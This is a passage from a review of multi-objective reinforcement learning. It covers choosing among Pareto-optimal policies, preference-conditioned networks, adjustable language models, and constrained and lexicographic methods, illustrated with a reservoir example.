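A longer and more accurate list isn't necessarily easier to choose from. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues write in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023) that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, while the decision maker usually wants one. They illustrate the difficulty with a four-objective version of the Nile problem. One common chart draws every solution as a line across four vertical axes, and the lines tangle. The alternative is a separate scatter plot for each pair of objectives, which makes one solution hard to follow from plot to plot.

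Grouping similar policies shortens the list, but policies with similar scores can behave very differently. Two reservoir policies might have the same average returns and very different risks of disaster. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, therefore group policies by both their returns and their behaviour. To summarise a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and pick out the five situations in which the choice of action matters most. The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions available there:

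$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. For a dam, the five situations might be months when releasing the wrong amount of water would cause a flood or empty the reservoir. The researchers measure how far apart any two policies are in their returns and, separately, in their five situations. A search algorithm tries many groupings and keeps those that offer the best compromises between grouping policies with similar returns and grouping policies with similar situations.

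They compared this with a standard method that groups policies by returns alone or by behaviour alone. On a measure of the range and quality of the groupings, with a maximum of 4, their method had a substantial advantage on only one of four simulated tasks, where it scored 2.45 against 1.75. The differences on the others were small, with scores of 1.73 against 1.66, 2.46 against 2.42, and 2.61 against 2.62. The measure shows how neatly the policies fall into groups, but not whether the groups help anyone choose.

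Their case study, a car on a busy motorway, better illustrates the possible benefit. The car should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right-hand lane. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions well, so the trade-off was between speed and lane. Groups based on returns had little in common with groups based on behaviour, and most agreement scores were close to chance. Three fast policies had similar returns, but videos showed that two overtook flexibly while the third stayed far behind the car in front and overtook hesitantly, which could be dangerous on a real road. A decision maker who saw only the returns would have treated the three as interchangeable. However, Osika and colleagues watched the videos themselves, and they describe user studies as a critical next step.

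Another way to shorten a list is to narrow the range of utility functions it has to serve. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for cases where each objective is the benefit to a different group of people. They assume that the decision maker will judge a policy by some generalised mean of the $N$ groups' returns:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_N^p}{N} \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \leq 1$$

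At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to groups that do badly, and in the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity, only the worst-off group counts. The engineers build a portfolio, a small set of policies chosen so that for every value of $p$, at least one achieves a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score. The decision maker therefore needn't choose $p$ in advance.

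The algorithm starts at a low value of $p$ and trains the best policy for it. It then searches upwards for a value of $p$ up to which this policy still achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best score, trains a new policy there, and repeats the process until $p$ reaches 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to $\ln \kappa / \ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. The number of groups doesn't appear in that formula. Requiring 99 per cent of the best score instead of 90 per cent can make the portfolio about ten times as large.

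None of the experiments needed a portfolio of more than ten policies. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone and has enough staff to call only some of them in person each week. The policies decided whom to call, and the reward functions favoured different age, income or education groups. A single well-chosen policy achieved at least 92.4 per cent of the best score at every value of $p$ tested, and two achieved 98.2 per cent. Seven policies picked at random achieved 66.7 per cent. The best score came from a fixed set of pre-trained policies, so better policies may exist outside that set. Kim and colleagues describe the work as a secondary analysis, and they don't report that ARMMAN's staff chose a policy from the portfolio.

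Portfolios are this short partly because generalised means treat all groups alike. If the two groups at the reservoir are power users and farmers, B has the highest average (6.5), the highest score for the worse-off group (5) and the highest value of every mean in between, so the ideal portfolio would contain only B. That suits an operator who wants to treat both groups equally, but a ministry that gives farmers priority would never see C or D.

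### Reservoirs, epidemics and clinics

Reservoir management was an early application. Roijers and colleagues describe a method by Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli that learns many policies from historical data about how a system moved from one state to the next. Learning from past data suits dams because no operator would let an agent experiment with a real one. Policies can also be trained in a simulator, as the Nile policies were, but the governments involved would then have to trust the simulator as well as agree on a choice.

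Epidemic control raises a similar conflict, between limiting infections and limiting economic damage. Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, designed a decision tool for COVID-19 with three levels of restriction: few or no measures, a public health emergency response, and a strict lockdown. At each decision point, the tool uses the latest case numbers to re-estimate how fast the disease spreads under each level. It then finds the best policy for each of a range of weights on economic cost and simulates each policy many times. Policymakers see the likely infections and economic losses for each policy, with uncertainty bands, and choose one.

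For Beijing on 10 February 2020, the options included suppressing the disease, slowing its spread, and locking down periodically. Choosing one doesn't commit the city for long. In the experiments, officials only had to choose which of three levels to apply for the next seven days, and could then reconsider with better data. That makes choosing from the set much less daunting than picking a 20-year plan for a river.

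Wan and colleagues tested their policies in simulations of six Chinese cities, from day 12 to day 120 of their data. The policies generally achieved better combinations of infections and economic cost than fixed rules, such as imposing a lockdown when daily cases pass a threshold. The researchers also tried two kinds of policy, one using a neural network and the other simple thresholds for the number of infectious people. The network was sometimes better, but only slightly, so officials could have used rules they could read and explain with little loss in performance.

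The simulated epidemics followed the same type of model that the tool used for planning, which favours the tool, but the results held up under a different epidemic model. The researchers' estimate of economic losses was cruder, because they inferred it from how much less people moved around than in 2019. The study was a retrospective simulation in which no government used the tool. Wan and colleagues suggest presenting the policies to a committee to choose from, or to citizens for discussion or a vote.

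In medicine, a clinician also makes one decision at a time and can reconsider at the next visit. A tool could list every treatment that is best under some reasonable weighting of symptoms against side effects. If one drug is best under every such weighting, the clinician can prescribe it without settling how much the patient minds the side effects. If two drugs remain, the choice depends on the patient's priorities, and the clinician can ask about them. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy worked on learning from clinical trial data with several reward functions as early as 2010, and *Navigating Trade-offs* cites their paper as a medical application. However, their paper was about analyzing trial data rather than doctors prescribing from such a list.

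## The view that the balance should be adjustable while the system runs

A list of finished policies suits a choice that will stand for months, but some choices last only a few hours. The reservoir's night-shift controller might want extra power on a hot evening, when air conditioners push up demand, and extra water for the farms before dawn. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* (Weber, Swazinna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gas turbine, whose operator may want as much power as possible when demand is high, and at other times prefer to save fuel, reduce wear or cut emissions. Needs also differ between people and tasks. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes a virtual assistant that should be thorough about the weather but brief when giving turn-by-turn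 directions.

Retraining for every such change would be far too slow. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026), 750,000 training steps with one simulated truck took about 30 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Switching between stored policies is quick, but the number of policies can become unmanageable. With one policy for every set of weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 policies, three need 66 and nine need 43,758. A search that skips redundant weights would need fewer policies, but the number would still grow quickly as objectives are added.

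Supporters of adjustable systems prefer a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes the objectives' weights as an input. The idea became practical for large problems around 2019. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) studied tasks in which the importance of the objectives changes over time, and built a deep Q-learning network whose estimates depend on the current weights.

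### Training one policy for every set of weights

Many recent systems train two networks together: a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts returns. At the start of each episode the algorithm draws a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ at random, say 0.7 on power and 0.3 on irrigation, and keeps it until the episode ends. Both networks receive the weights along with the state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$ gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts one return per objective:

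$$\mathbf{V}_\phi(s, \mathbf{w}) = (V_1, \dots, V_d)$$

These predictions are unweighted, but the critic still needs the weights as an input because they affect what the agent does next, and so how much power and water it will deliver.

After each action, the algorithm works out how much better or worse things went on each objective than the critic had predicted. This difference is the action's advantage. In its simplest form, with $s'$ as the next state, it is

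$$A_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s', \mathbf{w}) - V_i(s, \mathbf{w})$$

The weights then combine the advantages into one number:

$$A_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i A_i$$

Suppose a large release of water has an advantage of −2 for power and +3 for irrigation. With weights of 0.7 on power and 0.3 on irrigation, the combined advantage is −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5, and training makes the release less likely. With the weights swapped, it is −0.6 + 2.1 = 1.5, and training makes the release more likely. The same experience therefore changes the network differently under different weights.

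The truck system and several others make the update with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A_{\mathbf{w}},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_{\mathbf{w}}\big)\big]$$

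where "clip" holds the ratio between two limits, such as 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing. Meanwhile the critic learns to reduce the squared error of its predictions for each objective. The algorithm then draws new weights and repeats the whole process. After training, the user supplies the weights and the network needs no further learning.

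Training on one set of weights at a time can waste what the agent has learned under others. Suppose the network has discovered policy B with a weight of 0.6 on power, but at equal weights it still behaves like D. An ordinary update at equal weights uses only the network's predictions for equal weights. Yang and colleagues' method, envelope Q-learning, also looks at its predictions for other weights and picks the one that is best by the current weights:

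$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\, \mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

$\mathbf{Q}$ is the list of predicted returns for an action, and $\mathbf{y}$ is the target the network learns to predict. B is better than D at equal weights, so the update would use B. Yang and colleagues report a twofold average improvement on the video game Super Mario Bros. over a method without this step.

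### Conflicting signals and collapsed policies

With a weight of 0.6 on power, the large release has a combined advantage of −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so the network learns nothing from it. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on simulated robots and found that combining the advantages early could cancel 60 to 65 per cent of their total size. Their method, D<sup>3</sup>PO, calculates PPO's clipped term for each objective separately and applies the weights last:

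$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\big]$$

Apart from differences in how the two versions scale the advantages, the order matters only when clipping takes effect. Suppose training has already made the release 1.3 times as likely, past the limit of 1.2. The positive term for irrigation is capped and no longer raises the probability. PPO doesn't cap the negative term for power here, so that term lowers the probability. If the algorithm had combined the advantages first, they would have cancelled and left the overshoot uncorrected.

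Some cancellation is legitimate, because a release that gains as much as it loses is neutral at those weights. The figure of 60 to 65 per cent therefore overstates how much useful information is lost. The experiments are better evidence, because performance fell considerably when Ambadkar and colleagues went back to combining the advantages early. On a simulated humanoid robot, the policy then learned the same trade-off whatever the weights.

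That failure, known as collapse, is a general risk for preference-conditioned policies. Nothing in the basic method forces the network to respond to the weights, and one safe, average behaviour may earn a reasonable score under most of them. D<sup>3</sup>PO discourages collapse with a penalty:

$$\big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha \|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}'\|_1\big)^2$$

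Here $\mathbf{w}'$ is a slightly altered copy of $\mathbf{w}$. The first term measures how much the policy's behaviour differs between the two sets of weights, and $\alpha$ sets how much it should differ for a change of that size. This rule is questionable for the reservoir, where B stays the best policy over a wide range of weights, so behaviour shouldn't change within that range.

Even so, D<sup>3</sup>PO did well against five other methods given the same number of interactions with each task. Its hypervolume, the usual measure of coverage, was 403,000 on the humanoid, against 208,000 for the next best method, and 135,000 against 120,000 on a hopping robot. On a building-control task with nine objectives, three of the other methods failed to finish within five days. D<sup>3</sup>PO covered 22 per cent more volume than the better of the remaining two, but its average utility over randomly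 drawn weights was less than 2 per cent higher, so a large gain in volume can make little difference to a typical user.

C-MORL, the next best method on the humanoid, trains a collection of policies. In this test, then, a single network did better than specialised ones, whereas supporters of a fixed balance fear it would do worse. The specialised policies might catch up with a larger training budget. Ambadkar and colleagues note that the original tests of two of the other methods used six to eight times as many interactions as their papers stated.

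### A slider that moves smoothly

D<sup>3</sup>PO still maximises a weighted sum, so it can't reliably find policy C. A slider for these weights would also be awkward to use at the reservoir, because the policy would jump suddenly from B to D.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this by using the weights differently. They measure how far each objective falls short of an ideal score $z_i$, which is at least as high as any policy can reach, and apply the weights to these shortfalls:

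$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{d} \exp\left(\frac{w_i (z_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

When the smoothing parameter $\tau$ is close to zero, maximising $u$ means making the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible. If the ideal score at the reservoir is 10 for both objectives, policy C falls short by 6 on power and 4 on irrigation. With weights of 0.4 on power and 0.6 on irrigation, both weighted shortfalls are 2.4. The largest weighted shortfall is 3 for B, 4 for D and 6 for A, so maximising $u$ selects C.

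If policies may act at random, the outcome also changes gradually as the user moves the slider. The next table gives the average returns for power and irrigation when the agent can mix B and D in any proportion and $\tau$ is close to zero.

| Weight on power | Weighted sum | Smallest maximum shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (8, 5) | (7.06, 5.59) |
| 0.5 | (8, 5) | (6.15, 6.15) |
| 0.4 | (8, 5) | (5.16, 6.77) |
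| 0.3 | (0, 10) | (4.07, 7.46) |

Kubo and colleagues prove that this holds generally for problems with finitely many states and actions. Each set of positive weights leads to exactly one outcome, which is on the Pareto front. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights produces only a proportionately small change in the outcome. Every point on the front is also the best outcome for some set of weights.

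The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence there is experimental. Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on eight tasks with a limited choice of actions. Their full method had an average rank of 1.75 by hypervolume, against 4.25 for a weighted sum in the same software. The ranks by average utility were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error. They ran only a partial version on eight further tasks with continuous actions, because the full update was harder to keep stable. This version tied for first by hypervolume among the methods that didn't learn a model of the environment. The smooth outcomes in the reservoir example also rely on the lotteries that many organisations would refuse.

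### Asking for an outcome

An operator who wants 4 points of power and 6 of irrigation might prefer to enter those numbers instead of weights, which specify the desired result only indirectly. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) presents a network whose inputs are the state, the desired return for each objective and the number of steps in which to achieve it.

The network learns by imitating its own past runs. Suppose an early run of the reservoir, with random releases for 12 months, earned 3 points of power and 4 of irrigation, including 1 of each in the first month. Ignoring discounting, the first month becomes a training example with a desired return of (3, 4) and 12 months to go, and the second becomes one with a desired return of (2, 3) and 11 months to go. In each case, the network is trained to output the release the agent actually made that month. A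 poor run still shows how to get a poor result, so the algorithm can learn from every run it keeps.

Random releases rarely lead to good outcomes, so the algorithm alternates between training the network and using it to collect new runs. It also limits the size of the data set and keeps runs whose returns are spread across the range. This method has no critic and doesn't maximise a weighted sum, so C is no harder to request than B. But high returns can come from luck. A wet year may produce them whatever the agent does, and the network would learn to copy that year's releases whenever someone asked for a high return, even in a drought.

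A user who enters weights has to know how much a unit of one objective is worth in units of another, but not what the system can achieve. A user who enters an outcome can skip that comparison but has to know which outcomes are possible. A request for (9, 9) lies beyond the reservoir's front, so the network can't have learned how to meet it from any past run. A request for (3, 4) is also a mistake, because the network targets the requested return even though B would give more of both objectives. Reymond and colleagues expect the decision maker to look over the Pareto front before choosing, so in practice their design adds an adjustable network to the list of outcomes from the previous view.

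### A simulated turbine and a simulated truck

Turbines, like dams, suit learning from past data, and Weber and colleagues at Siemens trained their policy from logs. They first trained a group of neural networks on the logs to predict how the plant would respond to each action. They then trained the policy entirely inside this learned simulation, with random weights on the objectives for each run. The algorithm calculates rewards from the predicted states, so the logs needn't record rewards, and the engineers can choose the objectives after collecting the data.

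They tested the method on an industrial benchmark, a simulation with the delays, noise and hidden variables typical of turbines. The agent adjusts three controls, called velocity, gain and shift. Its reward at each step is

$$r = -C - \Omega_F F - \Omega_S \sum_{k=1}^{10} (S_{t-k} - \mu_S)^2$$

$C$ is consumption and $F$ is fatigue, meaning wear on the machine. The last term measures stress and grows when the shift control $S$ moves far from its recent average $\mu_S$. The user sets $\Omega_F$ and $\Omega_S$, the weights on fatigue and stress, relative to a fixed weight of 1 on consumption.

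Increasing the weight on fatigue made fatigue fall faster and consumption rise. Increasing the weight on stress made the shift control move more gently, without harming other aspects of performance. At the benchmark's standard weights, the adjustable policy had an average return of −195, which Weber and colleagues describe as on a par with methods trained only for those weights.

In a simpler experiment, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it at a chosen position. The adjustable policy performed about as well as policies trained with the same method for a single setting. Weber and colleagues also moved the target by two metres mid-run. With a high weight on keeping the pole upright, the cart moved carefully and the pole hardly tilted. With a lower weight, the policy let the pole swing through and the cart reached the new position sooner. An engineer using a single reward would have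 had to predict which behaviour the user wanted.

Both experiments used favourable data, logged from uniformly random actions that explore a system widely. A real plant's logs mostly record cautious operation near its normal settings. A model trained on such logs could be badly wrong about the behaviour needed for an unusual balance between objectives.

The truck in Pathare and colleagues' study is a simulated 44-tonne vehicle on three kilometres of three-lane motorway. About once a second it can change its desired speed or following distance, or move to another lane. There are three objectives, all in euros:

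| Objective | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safety | 4.41 for reaching the destination, −1,000 for a collision |
| Time | −50 per hour for the driver |
| Energy | −0.50 per kilowatt-hour |

Giving every objective a price, as Knox and colleagues recommend, makes the weights easier to interpret. Doubling the weight on energy relative to the driver's time has the same effect as doubling the price of electricity, so a haulage company could set these two weights from its bills. About half of the study's training episodes use the weight at which the current policies seem to have the most room for improvement, and the rest use weights selected earlier.

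Pathare and colleagues tested 500 sets of weights on five trips each, and kept the undominated policies that had no collisions. On an empty road, 19 policies remained, and 17 of them always reached the destination. The slowest of the 17 averaged 19 metres per second and cost €1.63 in energy and €2.20 in driver's pay. The fastest averaged 23 metres per second and cost €2.35 in energy and €1.80 in driver's pay. The lowest total cost was €3.74, close to the theoretical minimum of €3.68 for a constant speed. Users could therefore choose from a sensible range of behaviour without retraining.

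Some settings produced behaviour that nobody would want. One of the undominated policies drove along the empty motorway at about 6 kilometres an hour and ran out of time after 340 metres. It was undominated because no other policy used less energy. In heavy traffic, only 5 of the 17 undominated policies reached the destination on every trip. A company that gave drivers the full range of weights would have to either test the whole range, as supporters of a fixed balance warn, or block part of it.

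The study is weaker evidence on safety. Five trips without a collision cover only 15 kilometres, far too short a distance to reveal a rare danger. The €1,000 penalty represents only the owner's share of an insurance claim, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. A cautious user can raise the weight on safety, but this also raises the reward for arriving, because the penalty and the reward belong to the same objective. Pathare and colleagues also added a rule that blocks lane changes when the gaps between vehicles are too small, whatever weights the user has entered. Without it, they found fewer collision-free policies.

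They also compared their system with an earlier one based on deep Q-learning. After 500,000 steps, the average utility over 50 test weights was −0.30 for the new system and −22.7 for the old one. When an evaluator picked the best learned policy for each weight, the new system's average rose to 0.34, so the network didn't always use the best policy it had learned for a given weight.

### Adjustable language models

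Language models can be adjustable in the same way. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Separate reward models score the finished answer for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Training a separate language model for every weighting of these scores would take a huge amount of computing, so developers have looked for ways to cover many weightings with a few models or just one.

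Rewarded Soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs one model per reward. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* explains, all of them start from the same initial model, and each trains on its own reward. When a user chooses weights, the software averages the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a network behaves:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \theta^{(m)}$$

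If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a value of 0.3. Averaging takes no extra training, but this means that training has never tested or improved the blended models. If averaging the networks for reservoir policies A and D produced a policy that scored exactly halfway between them, it would achieve (5, 5), which is worse than B. A later method, Bone Soups, tries to reach better compromises by training each model on an uneven mixture of the rewards before averaging. Another approach mixes the models' predictions for each token instead of their parameters, but then every model has to run for every token.

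The request can instead go in a single model's prompt. Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, puts a target score for each reward in the prompt, much as a user of a Pareto Conditioned Network requests an outcome. Its developers therefore need to know the range of each score. Other methods put the weights in the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a prompt might begin with "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective and the user's question. The model trains with PPO on the weighted rewards, and a critic estimates each objective separately, as in the reservoir example.

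The paper mainly examines which weights to use in training. Its experiments draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine whether most draws fall near equal weights or near the extremes. Draws near equal weights worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but they made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Draws near the extremes restored it. The paper reports that Wang and colleagues (2024), in earlier work on Conditional Language Policy, another method for adjustable models, also found a prompt-based model particularly sensitive to the choice of distribution, and easier to steer when the distribution was narrower.

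Engineers can't know in advance which weights will be difficult, so the paper's method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training:

$$\max_\theta \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}(\theta, \mathbf{w})\big]$$

$\mathbf{J}(\theta, \mathbf{w})$ is the list of average scores the model achieves when its prompt contains the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $p$ is the distribution of weights. Training starts with all weights equally likely. In each round, the model answers a batch of questions under weights drawn from $p$. If its answers score badly when humour has a high weight, the algorithm shifts $p$ so that such weights come up more often, then trains the model on the new mixture.

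The researchers compared MAESTRO with other single-model methods, with combinations of several models and with training a separate model for each set of weights. They used two collections of prompts about helpfulness and safety, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and a summarisation task, with up to three rewards at a time. MAESTRO had the best front on most tasks, and its largest advantages were at the weights that a fixed distribution had covered poorly. Training took 8.95 hours of GPU time, less than half as long as the fastest alternative and a tenth as long as training a model for each set of weights.

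MAESTRO does not distinguish between two causes of a low weighted score. The model may need more training at those weights, or it may already be doing as well as possible on a difficult combination. MAESTRO trains the model more in either case, and the extra training is wasted in the second.

Making harmlessness adjustable also lets users turn it down, a problem that doesn't arise with the reservoir. In the paper's example, a request for 80 per cent harmlessness comes before a question about how to make a bomb. A user could request 0 per cent instead, and the model will have been trained on weights close to that. Developers could restrict the range or put the weights in a part of the prompt that users can't edit, but then they would be fixing some of the balance themselves.

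Some commercial language models already have a reasoning-effort setting, which lets users get more thorough reasoning in exchange for slower, more expensive responses. To the user, the setting looks like a weight on thoroughness, whether the developer trained the model to respond to it or capped how much text the model produces before it answers. Such a setting is therefore not, by itself, evidence of preference-conditioned training.

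## The view that people should set limits and priorities, not weights

An operator may find it easier to name a minimum than a weight. Suppose a supply contract requires the reservoir to deliver at least 4 points of power every season, and beyond that the operator wants to give the farms as much water as possible. Supporters of limits and priorities want people to give an agent this instruction directly. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a paper from another branch of machine learning, asserts that users generally find it much easier to rank objectives than to give them exact weights, though for some objectives only a partial ranking comes naturally.

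### The policy that no weights select

If each policy delivers its average score every season, A, B and C all satisfy the contract, and C supplies the most irrigation. But a weighted sum never selects C, so an operator with a slider would have to use B, which gives the farms less water in order to generate power that the contract doesn't require.

Kubo and colleagues' rule minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. Among the four policies, it selects C whenever the weight on power is between 2/7 (about 0.29) and 5/11 (about 0.45). In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that a rule of this kind can reach every policy on the front, even when policies are deterministic. But the operator would still be entering weights, and could not tell from a weight of 0.4 that power will stay at 4 or above.

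### Averages and single seasons

Defenders of weights can reply that the operator doesn't need C. Running B in half the seasons and D in the rest gives

$$0.5 \times (8, 5) + 0.5 \times (0, 10) = (4, 7.5)$$

On average, that gives as much power as C and 1.5 points more irrigation. However, at a weight of 5/13 on power, B, D and every mixture of them tie, so the weight can't determine how often to run each. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues regard this as a loss of control, and show that the shortfall rule avoids it. Under that rule, a weight of about 0.29 on power selects the equal mixture.

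The operator would still have good reason to refuse, because half the seasons would have no power. We can quantify this with a utility that equals the irrigation score if power is at least 4, and 0 otherwise.

| Choice | Utility of the average returns | Average utility of single seasons |
|---|---|---|
| B every season | 5 | 5 |
| C every season | 6 | 6 |
| B and D, half the seasons each | 7.5 | 2.5 |

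The mixture is best if the contract counts long-run averages, and worst if it applies to every season.

Comparing policies only by their average returns can exclude the one a user should choose. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient who wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort, so the utility is the product of the two scores. One treatment has an equal chance of scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the other always scores (0.45, 0.45). The first averages 0.5 on each objective, so it dominates the second, which a Pareto front of average returns would leave out. But a patient who takes the treatment once gets a utility of 0 from either outcome of the first and 0.2025 from the second. Röpke and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of returns, which keeps more candidate policies but can make the candidate set very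 large.

### How an agent learns to respect a limit

The standard way to train an agent under a limit uses averages. If the reservoir's average power has to be at least 4, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V_{\text{irrigation}}^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{power}}^\pi \geq 4$$

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual technique, which replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty:

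$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \left[ V_{\text{irrigation}}^\pi + \lambda \left( V_{\text{power}}^\pi - 4 \right) \right]$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when power is below the limit and lowers $\lambda$ when power is above it. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) describes some of these methods as a game between a learner, who chooses the policy, and a regulator, who adjusts the penalty.

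While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the agent is maximising irrigation plus $\lambda$ times power, which is an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes each round by 0.1 times the gap between the limit and the power achieved. If the agent finds the best policy every time, training goes like this:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Power | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 0 | 0.4 |
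| 2 | 0.4 | D | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | B | 8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | D | 0 | 0.8 |

From then on B and D alternate, so the average is again (4, 7.5). With smaller steps, $\lambda$ would settle near 5/8, where B and D tie. The weights at which they tie, 5/13 on power and 8/13 on irrigation, have the same ratio. C never appears, because no value of $\lambda$ makes it the best policy.

The limit therefore implies an exchange rate between power and irrigation. At a limit of 4, each extra point of power reduces irrigation by 5/8 of a point, so raising the limit to 5 would reduce irrigation from 7.5 to 6.875. Above 8, where the agent has to mix A with B, each extra point reduces irrigation by 2.5 points, four times as much. An operator who raised the limit from 8 to 9 might not know that the rate had changed. Engineers could display $\lambda$ beside the limit to show the operator how much irrigation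 is lost for the last point of power.

Teams also have to be careful about which policy they deploy. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves its guarantee for a mixture of the policies from training, and allows a small violation of the limit. A team that kept only the last policy in the example would get either 8 points of power or none. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved that their method's final policy converges, so violations in some training rounds can't be offset by good results in others. Individual seasons could still violate the limit if it applied to an average.

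To enforce the contract every season, engineers can have the agent count failed seasons. Suppose a season fails if it produces less than 4 points of power, and the limit is an average of zero failures. The agent then maximises irrigation minus $\lambda$ times the number of failed seasons. D scores $10 - \lambda$, while C has no failed seasons and scores 6, so C scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 4. The agent also has to observe how much power it has generated so far that season, so that its actions can depend on how close it is to failing.

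Engineers can also set limits on measures of risk, as in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025). The multiplier method generally solves problems with limits only approximately, but the paper shows that its version is exact under certain conditions.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

A person can also rank the objectives strictly, so that lower ones only break ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) present a family of algorithms for this and prove that they converge to optimal policies. At the reservoir, a strict order always leads to an extreme policy, A or D. Two policies rarely tie exactly, so the second objective seldom affects the choice.

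Strict priority makes more sense when one outcome is so bad that nothing could compensate for it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use such an outcome to identify when a single reward can't express someone's preferences. Ordinary utility theory assumes that if someone prefers a good harvest to a poor one, and a poor harvest to a dam collapse, some gamble between the good harvest and the collapse is as attractive as the poor harvest. A person who puts safety strictly first would reject every gamble that risks a collapse, however unlikely. The agent then needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and compares rewards only when the probabilities are equal.

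An operator who met this condition would leave the farms without water to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk of collapse. Most people wouldn't go that far, so practical methods usually relax the order.

One way is to allow some slack. If irrigation comes first with a slack of 4 points, the operator keeps every policy within 4 points of the best irrigation score, which leaves C and D, and then picks C because it generates more power. Another is to stop counting an objective beyond a threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) caps the estimated value of each action at a threshold $\tau_i$:

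$$\hat{Q}_i(s, a) = \min\big(\tau_i,\, Q_i(s, a)\big)$$

The driving agent first keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the most important objective, then compares those actions on the next objective. The same method can compare whole policies at the reservoir. If power is capped at 4, A, B and C each score 4 and D scores 0, and C is chosen because it has the best irrigation score of the three tied policies. Learning action by action is harder than comparing whole policies, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that one approach lacks the theoretical guarantees of ordinary Q-learning.

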